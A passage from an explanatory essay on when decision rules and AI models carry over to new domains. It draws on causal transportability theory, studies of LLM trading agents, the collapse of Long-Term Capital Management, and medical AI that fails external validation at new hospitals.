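The 42% estimate is correct only if the success rates of 90% for sealed items and 30% for others also hold for phones. Suppose sealed phones succeed only 80% of the time because a new model pushes prices down, and other phones succeed only 10% of the time because their faults are harder to spot. The true success rate is then 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 10 = 24%, but the agent would still calculate 42%. Because this is a shift in the rule, the correct diagram would have a square on the outcome, and the agent could not justify using the formula.

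Reweighting can be worse than doing nothing. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues describe two tasks in which a learner sees the same home outcomes and the same new cases. In one task, reweighting the home data to match the new cases cuts the error from 100% to almost zero. In the other, where the relevant cases have the opposite result in the new domain, it raises the error from zero to almost 100%.

The formula can also fail if the agent sorts items by the wrong feature. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that the researchers in Los Angeles recorded language skills instead of age. Language skills don't affect how well the treatment works, but they vary with age, which does. If New Yorkers differ in skills only because they learn languages younger, the doctors should use the Los Angeles result unchanged, but if New Yorkers are older, the doctors need to adjust it. The recorded data can look the same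 in both cases, which is why Pearl and Bareinboim call transportability a causal notion and not a statistical one. The textbook agent could make the same mistake by reweighting by photo quality. Clear photos of textbooks may come from careful owners, but if the website requires clear photos of every phone, they aren't evidence of a careful owner, and the agent would be far too optimistic.

The correction is different when the action itself changes the mix. If a drug alters a blood marker and the marker affects survival, the weights have to come from the marker levels patients have after treatment. Similarly, the agent should weight each kind of phone by its share after the agent starts buying. If dishonest sellers respond by listing more faulty phones at tempting prices, so that the share of sealed phones drops from 20% to 10%, the predicted success rate falls from 42% to 36%.

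When the rates differ, the agent might look at how other phone dealers have done. Pearl and Bareinboim allow this if nothing hidden affects both what the dealers choose to buy and how well they do. But experienced dealers may buy cheap phones because they can spot the good ones, and their results would then make the agent's rule look better than it is. *Meta-Transportability of Causal Effects* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives this combination, a hidden common cause and a square on the outcome, as the smallest diagram in which a causal effect can't be carried over at all.

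An agent can sometimes combine results from several home domains to predict a result in a new domain that no single one could predict. Suppose the agent is considering buying only used phones that come with a test report. In experiments with used laptops, 85% of those with a report were free of faults. In experiments with refurbished phones, 95% of sound phones and 10% of faulty ones sold at a profit. Together, these results predict that about 82% of used phones with a report would sell at a profit (0.85 × 95% + 0.15 × 10%). This assumes that reports are as reliable for phones as for laptops, that used phones sell like refurbished ones in the same condition, and that a report affects profit only by screening out faults.

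### Working without a complete diagram

An agent about to enter a new market seldom knows enough to draw the diagram. Pearl and Bareinboim concede that their method requires enough background knowledge to judge where two populations may differ. But they argue that any serious attempt to infer causes from observation needs similar knowledge, and that the analysis is still useful because it shows what knowledge is missing and how much the conclusion depends on it.

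In the phone example, the agent can check the share of sealed phones by browsing, so its main doubt is about the success rates. If sealed phones succeed 90% of the time, they contribute 18 of the 70 percentage points that the agent needs to break even. The other phones have to contribute the remaining 52 points, so they must succeed at least 65% of the time. The success rate for textbooks whose condition matters is 30%. The agent therefore needs to test whether unsealed phones do more than twice as well as those textbooks, and it has good reason to doubt that they will.

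The reply is weaker against causes the agent has never thought of. An agent that doesn't know about network locks won't draw a square for them, and it will still calculate a precise 42%. Bareinboim and Pearl suggest that algorithms might infer missing diagrams from data, but an algorithm that has data only on textbook sales can't discover how phones differ.

Anders Huitfeldt and co-authors have also criticised selection diagrams because some findings seem to carry over even though the diagram alone doesn't justify it. Suppose that a test report halves the failure rate for any kind of goods. Phones fail more often than laptops, so the diagram has a square on the outcome. But if the agent knows that 58% of phones without a report fail, it can still predict that 29% of phones with a report will fail. In *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms*, Cinelli and Pearl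 reply that such predictions rely on an extra assumption about the form of the relationship, and that they follow from the causal model once it includes that assumption. That seems right, but it also means that arrows and squares alone are sometimes not enough. Either way, the agent needs a reason to believe that reports will halve failures among phones too.

### Whether adaptable agents must know causes

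Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that an agent which adapts well enough to a large enough range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment, however it was built. This includes a neural network that adapts to new conditions without anyone drawing a diagram. Richens and Everitt measure adaptation by regret, the amount by which the agent's expected result falls short of the best possible one. As regret approaches zero, the model becomes exact.

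The proof works by recovering the model from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent will buy a phone only if it has at least a 70% chance of being sound. An observer tells the agent that someone has repaired a randomly chosen share of the phones, and raises that share until the agent starts to buy. If the agent starts at a quarter, it is behaving as though 60% of the phones were sound before the repairs, because 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.7. The observer can work out what causes what, and how strongly, by repeating this with many kinds of change.

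The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision doesn't affect the environment that determines its result. A doctor who predicts a patient's risk satisfies this, but a dealer whose purchases change what sellers do does not.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.
- The agent knows what has changed, and adapts without any practice under the new conditions.
- It does well under every mixture of a broad class of changes to the environment's variables, including those it can't observe.

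Richens and Everitt expect the proof to extend to agents whose decisions do affect the environment. They also expect that an agent that handles fewer changes would still have to know some of the causal relations, but they prove neither claim here. The theorem also has exceptions, but only in finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable changes the spread of results but never their average.

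None of this shows that any particular AI system has a causal model. The textbook agent has done well in one market, which is far less than the theorem requires. The theorem also doesn't show that training an agent for high reward will produce such a model, since the training data may not contain enough information to identify the causes. It covers only agents that get no practice in the new domain, so an agent that can practice could start with a poor model of phones, buy a few, and learn from the results.

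*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that decisions leave the environment unchanged. It proves that any agent that reliably achieves a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a world model, meaning estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The more steps the agent can handle, the more accurate the model must be. For example, suppose an event follows an action half the time, and an agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent. If the agent can handle goals of 11 steps, an observer can estimate the event's probability from the agent's choices to within 24 percentage points. With 101 steps, the margin is about 7 points.

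The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If an event happens 1% of the time, the margin at 101 steps is about 1.5 percentage points, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent might treat the event as impossible. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect performance by an agent that pursues only immediate results gives no information about these probabilities.

Their result also assumes that the agent can observe the whole environment, which has a finite number of possible states, and that the probabilities never change. It therefore applies to new goals in a familiar environment. An agent that could achieve almost any goal in the textbook market would need an accurate model of that market, but the model might contain nothing about phones.

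## Trading strategies that fail outside the conditions that made them look good

The theorems on transfer are most useful for a rule that already works well in its original domain. In financial markets, traders often believe they have such a rule when they don't. A trader who has made money for a year may be skilled at picking better trades than chance would. The trader may also have been lucky, held stocks while nearly all stocks rose, or tested the strategy on data that included the outcomes it was meant to predict. Of these, only skill can transfer to a new market.

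The textbook agent should question its own record in the same way. A steady profit over thousands of sales is very unlikely to be luck, but it could come from rising textbook prices. Suppose an agent buying books at random in the same weeks would have made $4 a book after costs. The rule then earned only $1 of the $5 profit per book. The other $4 came from exposure, which is the gain or loss from holding a kind of asset, regardless of which ones the agent picks.

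### The best of a hundred strategies

Suppose someone tests 100 worthless trading strategies, each with a 50% chance of making money in any month. Ten months can go 1,024 equally likely ways, and 11 of them contain at least nine wins, so each strategy has about a 1.1% chance of a record that good. If the strategies are independent, the chance that at least one of them manages it is

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{11}{1024}\right)^{100}\approx 66\%.$$

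Anyone who sees only the winner will be impressed, but its chance of making money next month is still 50%.

Now suppose that one of the 100 strategies is good and makes money in 70% of months. It has a 15% chance of winning nine or more months out of ten, while the 99 worthless strategies should produce about one such record between them. A strategy with that record therefore has only about a 12% chance of being the good one.

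AI agents make this problem worse because they can try out many strategies with little effort. In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gencay (2026) had a language model compose 100 stock-trading strategies and counted every test. Gencay scored them by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much the return fluctuates. The best strategy scored 1.69 on data from 2017 to 2021, compared with 1.15 for holding equal amounts of all the stocks. But the best of about 100 worthless strategies will typically score about 2.5 standard deviations above zero, which was 1.21 in this search. The winning strategy scored higher than that, but not by enough to rule out luck at the usual 95% standard. On data from 2022 to 2025, which the search had not used, its score fell to 0.18. It earned 4.7% over those four years, while holding all the stocks earned 40.8%.

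A longer record helps, but slowly. Gencay calculates that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about 11 years of results to be clearly distinguishable from chance, and the market may change in that time. Gencay's own gold-trading rules made 34% from 2007 to 2016, then lost 13% from 2017 to 2025 while gold itself returned 257%.

Researchers who build trading agents seldom adjust their results for the number of versions they tried. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found none that did. FinMem's designers chose the risk setting that earned their agent the most during the test itself.

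### Ninety-one runs and no significant skill

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, used 91 simulated runs of six small and mid-size language models from four companies to try to separate skill from the other explanations. The agents traded 56 large US stocks about once a week in three periods. Some runs used real names and dates, and others disguised both. The table gives the results of the disguised runs.

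| Period | S&P 500 fund | Range of the six models' average returns | Average share of money in stocks | Simple trend-following rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, rising market | +12.1% | −0.6% to +8.1% | 57% | +19.0% |
| 2022, falling market | −18.6% | −8.4% to +1.4% | 44% | −5.9% |
| 2020, crash and rebound | +17.2% | +0.9% to +25.4% | 49% | +67.4% |

All six models did better than the market in 2022, which could pass for skill. But they kept more than half their money out of stocks, so they would probably have lost less than the market whichever stocks they picked. To measure what exposure contributed, Wang fitted each run's daily return above cash, $r_t$, to the equation

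$$r_t = \alpha + \beta_1 f_{1,t} + \beta_2 f_{2,t} + \beta_3 f_{3,t} + \beta_4 f_{4,t} + e_t.$$

The four $f$ terms are the day's returns from holding the whole market and from favouring small companies, growth companies or recent winners. Each $\beta$ is the agent's exposure to one of these, and $e_t$ is the part of the day's return that remains unexplained. Alpha, $\alpha$, is the average return left after subtracting what the exposures earned. For example, if a portfolio is half in stocks and the market earns 12% more than cash, the market exposure contributes 6% to the portfolio's return above cash. If the portfolio earned 7% more than cash and its other exposures were zero, its alpha would be 1%.

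None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. In the median run, exposure accounted for 78% of the return. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to +0.1%. Wang also swapped the stock in each decision for a random one from the same sector on the same day. On average, the agents' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile of these random versions, where chance would give the 50th.

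One run of about a year is a weak test, because an alpha much below 14% a year would usually go undetected. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the gap between the best and worst models of 2026 was only 8.7 points. The average across all the runs is better evidence, and it suggests that any undetected edge is small. But the agents had only public prices and headlines, so the result doesn't cover agents with their own data. It also doesn't cover the largest models.

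The agents were much better at following instructions than at picking stocks. When Wang told one of them to keep 30% of its money in cash in uncertain or falling markets, the share of its money in stocks fell by an average of 30.3 percentage points. An agent might therefore carry out a good strategy reliably in a new market if someone else has found the strategy.

### Answers hidden in the test

Leakage occurs when a test gives a strategy information that nobody would have had at the time. Wang shows that a small timing error can cause it, using a rule that buys a stock for one day after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. Many tests match headlines to prices by date alone, so a headline published at 4:05 p.m. counts as known at that day's 4:00 p.m. close, and the rule appears to trade before the price has reacted. Tested this way on 2026 data, the rule earned 32.0 basis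 points per trade (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). When Wang released each headline at its true time and let the rule trade from the next opening, it lost 6.7 basis points per trade. Most of the difference came from 178 headlines published after the close.

A trading agent built on a language model can also look good because the model remembers what prices did from its training data. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five agents built on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. It compared their returns in mid-2021 and late 2024, when the market rose by nearly the same amount (13.8% and 13.4%). The agents' returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later period. When the researchers altered the news, prices and indicators that the agents received, 69% to 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same.

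The drop in returns is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Xu and colleagues point out, any comparison of this kind also changes the market conditions, and two periods with the same overall rise can still reward different stocks. Wang found that one model's recall of how individual stocks moved in 2022, without being given any data, had a correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves. Yet giving the model the real names didn't improve its forecasts. Memory can clearly leak into a test, but it is uncertain how much of any reported profit it explains.

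In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) hid names and dates from ten agents that traded Chinese stocks from January 2024 to April 2026, to limit the influence of memory. This changed how the agents behaved. In one check, a model that could see a company's stock code called the company a "defensive blue-chip" and bought more. Given the same numbers without the code, the model declined to trade in all 25 trials.

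Five of the ten disguised agents beat the index, which rose 37%. But when Zhu and colleagues split the returns into parts, they found that stock selection had cost nine of the ten agents money and had gained the tenth 0.2 points. GPT-5.5 had the second-highest return even though its stock selection cost it 14.9 points. Its return came mostly from the rise in Chinese stocks, so it is weak evidence that the agent would do well in a different market.

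### Live trading in 2025 and 2026

Live trading rules out leakage of future data. In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 200 agents for seven trading days in October 2026, each with $100,000 of pretend money at real prices. Together the agents gained 0.6%, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 gained 1.9%. Only 35 agents beat the fund. A week is too short to prove that the agents lack skill, but longer records are no better.

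*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports on two groups of agents that the researchers' own company operated. The first group traded real cryptocurrency through 3,505 accounts for 21 days in early 2026. The median account lost about half its value, though a 2.3% fee on every trade made profit hard for anyone. The second group traded mostly pretend money over the summer. In the final week, 15% of its active accounts made money, compared with 53% of human traders on the same exchange. These agents typically kept their leverage (borrowing to enlarge a position) at five to one whether markets were calm or volatile, and their median loss per trade grew from 11 basis points in the calmest markets to 98 in the most volatile.

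*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a contrary result, in which a pretend-money account gained 34.5% between March and August 2026 while the S&P 500 fund gained 14.4%. But fixed backup rules ran the account in place of the language models, its value fell further than the fund's along the way, and the result covers only one account over less than six months.

Yu, Li and You (2025), in *LiveTradeBench*, tested transfer more directly by having 21 models trade both US stocks and contracts on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. Over 50 trading days in 2025, all 21 made money in stocks, but only four did on Polymarket. GPT-4.1 had the best return in stocks, 6%, but lost 34% on Polymarket. The models' risk-adjusted results in the two markets were almost uncorrelated. Yu and colleagues conclude that each market needs its own strategy. Their results also fit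 a simpler explanation, that the models had no skill in stocks to transfer, because luck in one market doesn't predict luck in another.

### Long-Term Capital Management

Some strategies work for years and then fail. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) nearly went bankrupt in 1998. In *Arbitrage*, MacKenzie (2006) traces its methods to a group of bond traders John Meriwether led at the bank Salomon Brothers in the 1980s. MacKenzie interviewed several of these traders and some of their rivals.

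The group practised arbitrage, which means profiting from a gap between the prices of similar assets. For example, investors pay slightly more for the newest US government bonds because they are the easiest to sell. A trader can borrow and sell a new bond and buy a slightly older one. As the new bond ages, its extra value disappears and the trader profits, whichever way interest rates move. Before making a trade, Meriwether wanted to know why the gap existed.

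When the group expanded overseas, Salomon hired people who had grown up abroad, trained them in New York and sent them back. Price gaps in Japan typically came from tax rules and regulations that outsiders struggled to understand, and Meriwether thought knowing the culture mattered more than mathematical skill. One kind of Japanese trade made almost $1 billion in two years. The group used its existing method in a new domain but relied on local people to learn what caused the price gaps there.

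Meriwether and several colleagues later founded LTCM, which began trading in 1994. Its investors earned 42.8% after fees in 1995 and 40.8% in 1996. The fund also moved beyond bonds. It traded pairs of shares such as Royal Dutch and Shell, which were claims on the same business's income but sold at inconsistent prices. It bet that planned mergers would go through. And it sold five-year options on stock indices, which insure buyers against large price movements, because the option prices implied much larger movements than the indices had recently shown.

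The price gaps were tiny, often less than a tenth of a percentage point for government bonds, so LTCM used leverage to make them worth trading. In early 1998 it held about $27 of assets for every dollar of its own capital, so a 1% loss on the assets would have cost it about 27% of its capital. This leverage was high but not unusual, since the five largest investment banks averaged the same ratio at the end of that year.

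In August 1998 Russia defaulted on part of its debt, and investors rushed into the safest assets. Gaps that LTCM had expected to close grew wider, and the fund lost 44% of its capital in a month. In September, the banks on the other side of its trades feared that it would collapse and demanded as much collateral as they could get. Fourteen banks then put in $3.6 billion and took a 90% stake in the fund, because they expected a sudden sale of its assets to cost them more.

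### Did it fail because it left bonds?

LTCM lost heavily in its core business as well as in a new domain. MacKenzie reports that about two-thirds of its losses came from swap spreads, which were part of that core business, and index options, which lay outside bonds. A swap spread is the gap between the fixed interest rate in a swap (a contract to exchange fixed for variable interest payments) and the yield on a similar government bond. MacKenzie doesn't say how much of the two-thirds came from each kind of trade. The losses only partly support the popular account that LTCM failed because it left the bond market, which it understood, for stocks and mergers, which it didn't.

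LTCM's reasoning about the assets in its newer trades may have been sound, even though the trades lost money. The premium of Royal Dutch over Shell rose from about 8% to more than 17% during the crisis, then disappeared in 2001, as the fund had expected. On the options, banks claimed collateral by choosing prices unfavourable to LTCM, which caused around $1 billion of the September losses. One banker admitted that this was in the bank's interest if the fund was going to fail. The newer trades did make the fund more vulnerable to its trading partners.

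LTCM had expected its variety of trades to protect it, since a cancelled merger has nothing to do with Italian bonds. The correlation between its positions had been 0.1 or less, and the fund assumed 0.3 to be safe. In the crisis it rose to about 0.7. For $n$ positions of equal size, each with risk $\sigma$ and the same correlation $\rho$ with every other, the risk of the whole portfolio is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}+\left(1-\tfrac{1}{n}\right)\rho}.$$

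LTCM had thirteen major positions. If they had been equal, the rise in the correlation between them from 0.1 to 0.7 would have doubled the fund's overall risk, even if no single position had become riskier.

### Imitation

MacKenzie argues that such different trades lost money together because the same kinds of trader owned them. LTCM tried to keep its positions secret, but its profits were famous, and banks and other funds worked out similar trades. At first this probably helped LTCM, because more buyers made the price gaps close faster, but it also left fewer gaps to exploit. In July 1998, Salomon's new owner shut down the firm's US arbitrage desk and quickly sold its holdings, which pushed prices against everyone with similar positions. After the Russian default, other traders sold to cover their losses or because their managers lost patience. Their sales moved prices further and forced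 still more sales.

A general rush to safety would also have hurt LTCM, so MacKenzie looked for places where the two explanations predict different results. A rush to safety should widen swap spreads everywhere, but forced selling by arbitrageurs should widen them mainly where LTCM and its imitators had bet they would narrow.

| Country | LTCM's position on the swap spread | Rise in the spread, June–July to September 1998 |
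|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Bet that it would narrow | 40 basis points |
| United States | Bet that it would narrow | 23 basis points |
| Japan | Neutral overall | 7 basis points |
| France | Bet that it would widen | 6 basis points |

MacKenzie had price data for nine of LTCM's thirteen major positions. All nine fit the imitation account, and a rush to safety alone doesn't explain five of them. The attacks of 11 September 2001 also sent investors into safe assets, but Meriwether's next fund, which held similar trades on a much smaller scale, roughly broke even that month. Interviewees thought perhaps a tenth as much money was in such trades by then. MacKenzie got the prices from that later fund and many of the interviews from LTCM's own partners, who had reason to prefer an explanation other than recklessness. Still, the difference between countries is hard to explain without the crowd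 of imitators.

A trading strategy can stop working in its home domain even if the trader changes nothing, because imitators' trades, like the trader's own, move the prices it depends on. In many other fields, such as surgery, a good method keeps working when others adopt it. A strategy's record from before others copied it is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform afterward. Stress tests may not help either. LTCM had tested itself against a stock-market crash and an Italian default, but not against so many others having to sell the same things at once.

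AI agents may make the same trades without copying anyone. In the test by Fayaz and colleagues, all 50 agents built on Claude Opus 5.5 bought shares in the same chipmaker, including the ten that had no contact with other agents. Five of those ten bought at the same price in the same second. Their orders were simulated and couldn't move the market, but real ones might. If several companies run resale agents on one model, those agents may all find the same underpriced phones on the same morning and bid against one another. They may also all try to sell their phones in the week a new model comes out.

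## When medical AI moves to a new hospital or new users

A model that reads X-rays well in one hospital often doesn't read them well in the next, even though pneumonia looks much the same in Indiana as in New York. The model may have relied on something peculiar to the first hospital, the new hospital may supply different data, or the people using the model may behave differently from those who tested it. Medical AI does avoid the crowd of imitators that hurt Long-Term Capital Management, because a disease doesn't change when someone builds a model to detect it.

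Researchers check for such failures with external validation, testing a model on patients from places that supplied none of its training data. They usually report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A model that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has 1.

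### A model that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. They trained a neural network on images from two of them, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai in New York, and tested it on new patients from both and on patients from the third, in Indiana.

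| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

To catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, the network had to flag 29% of the images without pneumonia in the combined test and 77% of those in Indiana.

The combined score was so high because pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of images showed it, than at the NIH, where 1.2% did. As a result, 91% of the pneumonia images in the two collections came from Mount Sinai, and 80% of the other images came from the NIH. A rule that simply scores every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image will therefore correctly rank most pairs of one pneumonia image and one other image. Zech and colleagues tried this rule and got an AUC of 0.861.

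A separate network identified the source hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from both systems. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, but most regions of an image were enough to identify the hospital without it.

The network was no worse in Indiana than in either of its original hospitals taken alone. Its AUC of 0.931 came largely from comparing patients across the two hospitals, which no doctor needs to do. Relying on which hospital an image came from may also have made the network worse at detecting signs of pneumonia in the lungs. Zech and colleagues built training sets in which 5% of patients had pneumonia overall and varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals. With an equal split, the AUC was 0.739 in the original hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With nearly all the cases at Mount Sinai, it rose to 0.899 in the original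 hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the Indiana figures are imprecise, but the networks trained on the four unequal splits all did worse there than the one trained on the equal split.

Training and using a model in a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. Mount Sinai's wards and its emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell every time which of the two departments an image came from. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a model could use the department as a clue to the diagnosis. The researchers noticed the difference between the scanners only when they later looked through the images themselves.

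The textbook agent could make the same mistake if its records came from two websites, one full of bargains and the other full of junk. It might learn to recognise the first site's page layout, and its results would look excellent until it moved to a third site.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Thailand aims to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. The country has about 200 retina specialists for 4.5 million patients, according to the news site Fudzilla. An algorithm that reads photographs of the retina could help. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared one with human graders on 25,326 images from the national screening programme. But the comparison included only images clear enough to grade, and a nurse whose photo comes out blurred still has to decide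 what to do for the patient.

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used a deep learning system. They found that social and physical conditions in the clinics affected how well the model performed and how the nurses worked. Observation and interviews can reveal such problems, but they can't measure how much each one reduces accuracy.

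A later study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients while the algorithm gave results on the spot, and reports that it was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. Regional specialists also checked every image, and 31.5% of patients were referred for eye disease, poor eyesight or an ungradable photo. The study is good evidence for using the algorithm with specialist checks and referral for ungradable photos, but weaker evidence for using it in a clinic that has no specialist.

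### A sepsis alarm in four health systems

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that damages the body's organs. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model to warn of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. Outside researchers then found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026).

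*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests several reasons for the poor results, including the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alarm that depends on the order may come too late to be useful.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on data from its own past patients. The company reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong and colleagues tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems that had each tuned it first. To compare the systems, they set each system's alarm to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

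| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that triggers the alarm | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Visits without sepsis that set off the alarm | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Flagged visits that involved sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The company's AUCs held up this time, but a hospital needs to know much more than that. If Michigan had copied Emory's trigger of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. MetroHealth's model was the best at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it, yet a larger share of its alarms were false than in Oregon, because so few of MetroHealth's patients had sepsis. Such a shift in cases can make an alarm less useful even when the model itself performs better.

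The original version, running silently on the same patients, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and did worse than the new version at every site. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) notes that the original version's weights were fixed, whereas the new version is trained locally. This may explain part of the improvement, but Wong and colleagues didn't test the new version without local training. Their figures also exclude 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each site, under a rule for patients who had no blood count in their first hour. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version.

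### Good models, unsuccessful users

A model can also fail because a different kind of person is using it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 adults in the UK medical scenarios to imagine themselves in, such as a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to list the possible conditions and choose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they normally would. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and had other language models play the patients.

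| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients with a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People with a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People without a model, who mostly relied on internet searches or their own knowledge, chose the right action about as often as people with one. The group without a model was better at naming conditions, with odds of success 1.76 times as high.

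Information got lost in both directions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of conversations, often because they had not received all the facts. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers studied closely, the user's first message was incomplete. Users then left out about half of the relevant conditions from their final answers. This is understandable, since the models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation and only a third of those were right. The models also gave inconsistent advice. When two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

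A medical exam question already contains the relevant facts, whereas a patient has to decide which facts to mention, and a doctor learns to ask for the rest. The models had shown that they could answer exam questions, but the new task also required them to interview the patient.

The participants weren't ill, and they used models from 2024, which are far weaker than today's. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but consider it unclear whether their users will do better. A model that asks better questions could plausibly close much of the gap. Researchers would need to test this with people, because neither exam questions nor simulated patients were a reliable substitute in the study. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a scenario's conditions while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. When the task was to name conditions,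 simulated patients and people found different scenarios easy.

### How often performance drops

In 2022, Alice Yu and colleagues reviewed 86 deep-learning algorithms for medical images. According to Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, 70 of them (81%) were less accurate on outside data, and 21 (24%) were substantially less accurate. But 44 lost very little or no accuracy.

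In *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025) looked for newer studies of CT and MRI models that reported results both in the original setting and elsewhere, and found only six. The median fall in AUC was small, about 0.03, but a small median doesn't rule out a serious failure in one model. A model for detecting neck fractures correctly cleared 94% of fracture-free patients in its original setting but only 70% in a group of older trauma patients. The second test was small, with 50 fractures and 50 patients without one. In two of the other studies, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared rose in the new setting.

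How much accuracy drops depends on what changes. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (2026) lists a brain-scan model whose accuracy went from 96.4% to 98.2% at an outside hospital. Another model, tested each time on a language group left out of its training, fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65%. A new language changes far more for a model like the second than a new hospital does for one that reads scans.

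Who runs the test also matters. *Machine Learning for Intraoperative Bleeding Prediction in Patients Undergoing Surgery* (2026), a review of 23 studies, includes a model that had an AUC of 0.85 in its original setting and 0.80 in its developers' own external test. The AUC fell to 0.63 when a separate team tested the model at hospitals in several countries. Only 6 of the 23 studies included any external test. In *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Early Detection and Risk Stratification*, a 2026 review of diabetes models, the figure was 11 of 47. The published drops in performance come from the minority of models tested elsewhere, and nobody knows how the rest would perform.

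Newer models don't always transfer better. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer* (2026) found that internal AUCs rose slightly between 2019 and 2026 while external AUCs fell. These were different models tested on different patients, so the trend might reflect harder tests as well as weaker models.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a model makes predictions about current patients, but the clinicians treating them don't see the predictions. The hospital can then compare them with what happens to the patients, without putting anyone's care at risk.

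*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent trial in Toronto of a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. The model had an AUC of 0.90 on images held back from the original data. In the silent trial, its AUC was 0.50, and it flagged every kidney as needing surgery.

The team noticed that the new patients were younger and had more blockages on the right side, but adding age and side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause of the low AUC was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to about 0.85. After retraining, the model reached 0.91 in a second silent trial, though it still flagged 46% of the kidneys that didn't need surgery.

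The team found the true cause by changing one thing at a time and measuring the result. An agent that only compared the two groups of patients would probably have blamed age, since the age difference was large and a medically plausible cause.

Hospitals are still working out how to run silent trials. A British lung-cancer project, described in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026), first ran its software in a silent trial and used the results to choose its settings. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, launched an international collaboration to promote local evaluation. But *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) cites a review that found no formal guidance for silent trials and wide variation in how researchers report them.

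A silent trial can reveal a wrong file format or a badly set alarm, but not the kind of failure that Bean and colleagues found, because nobody uses the model's advice. It also requires that the outcome become known whatever the model predicted, as when doctors eventually discover whether an infant needs surgery. The textbook agent could list the phones it would have bought, but it would seldom learn which were faulty, because somebody else would own them.

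### The Swedish mammography trial

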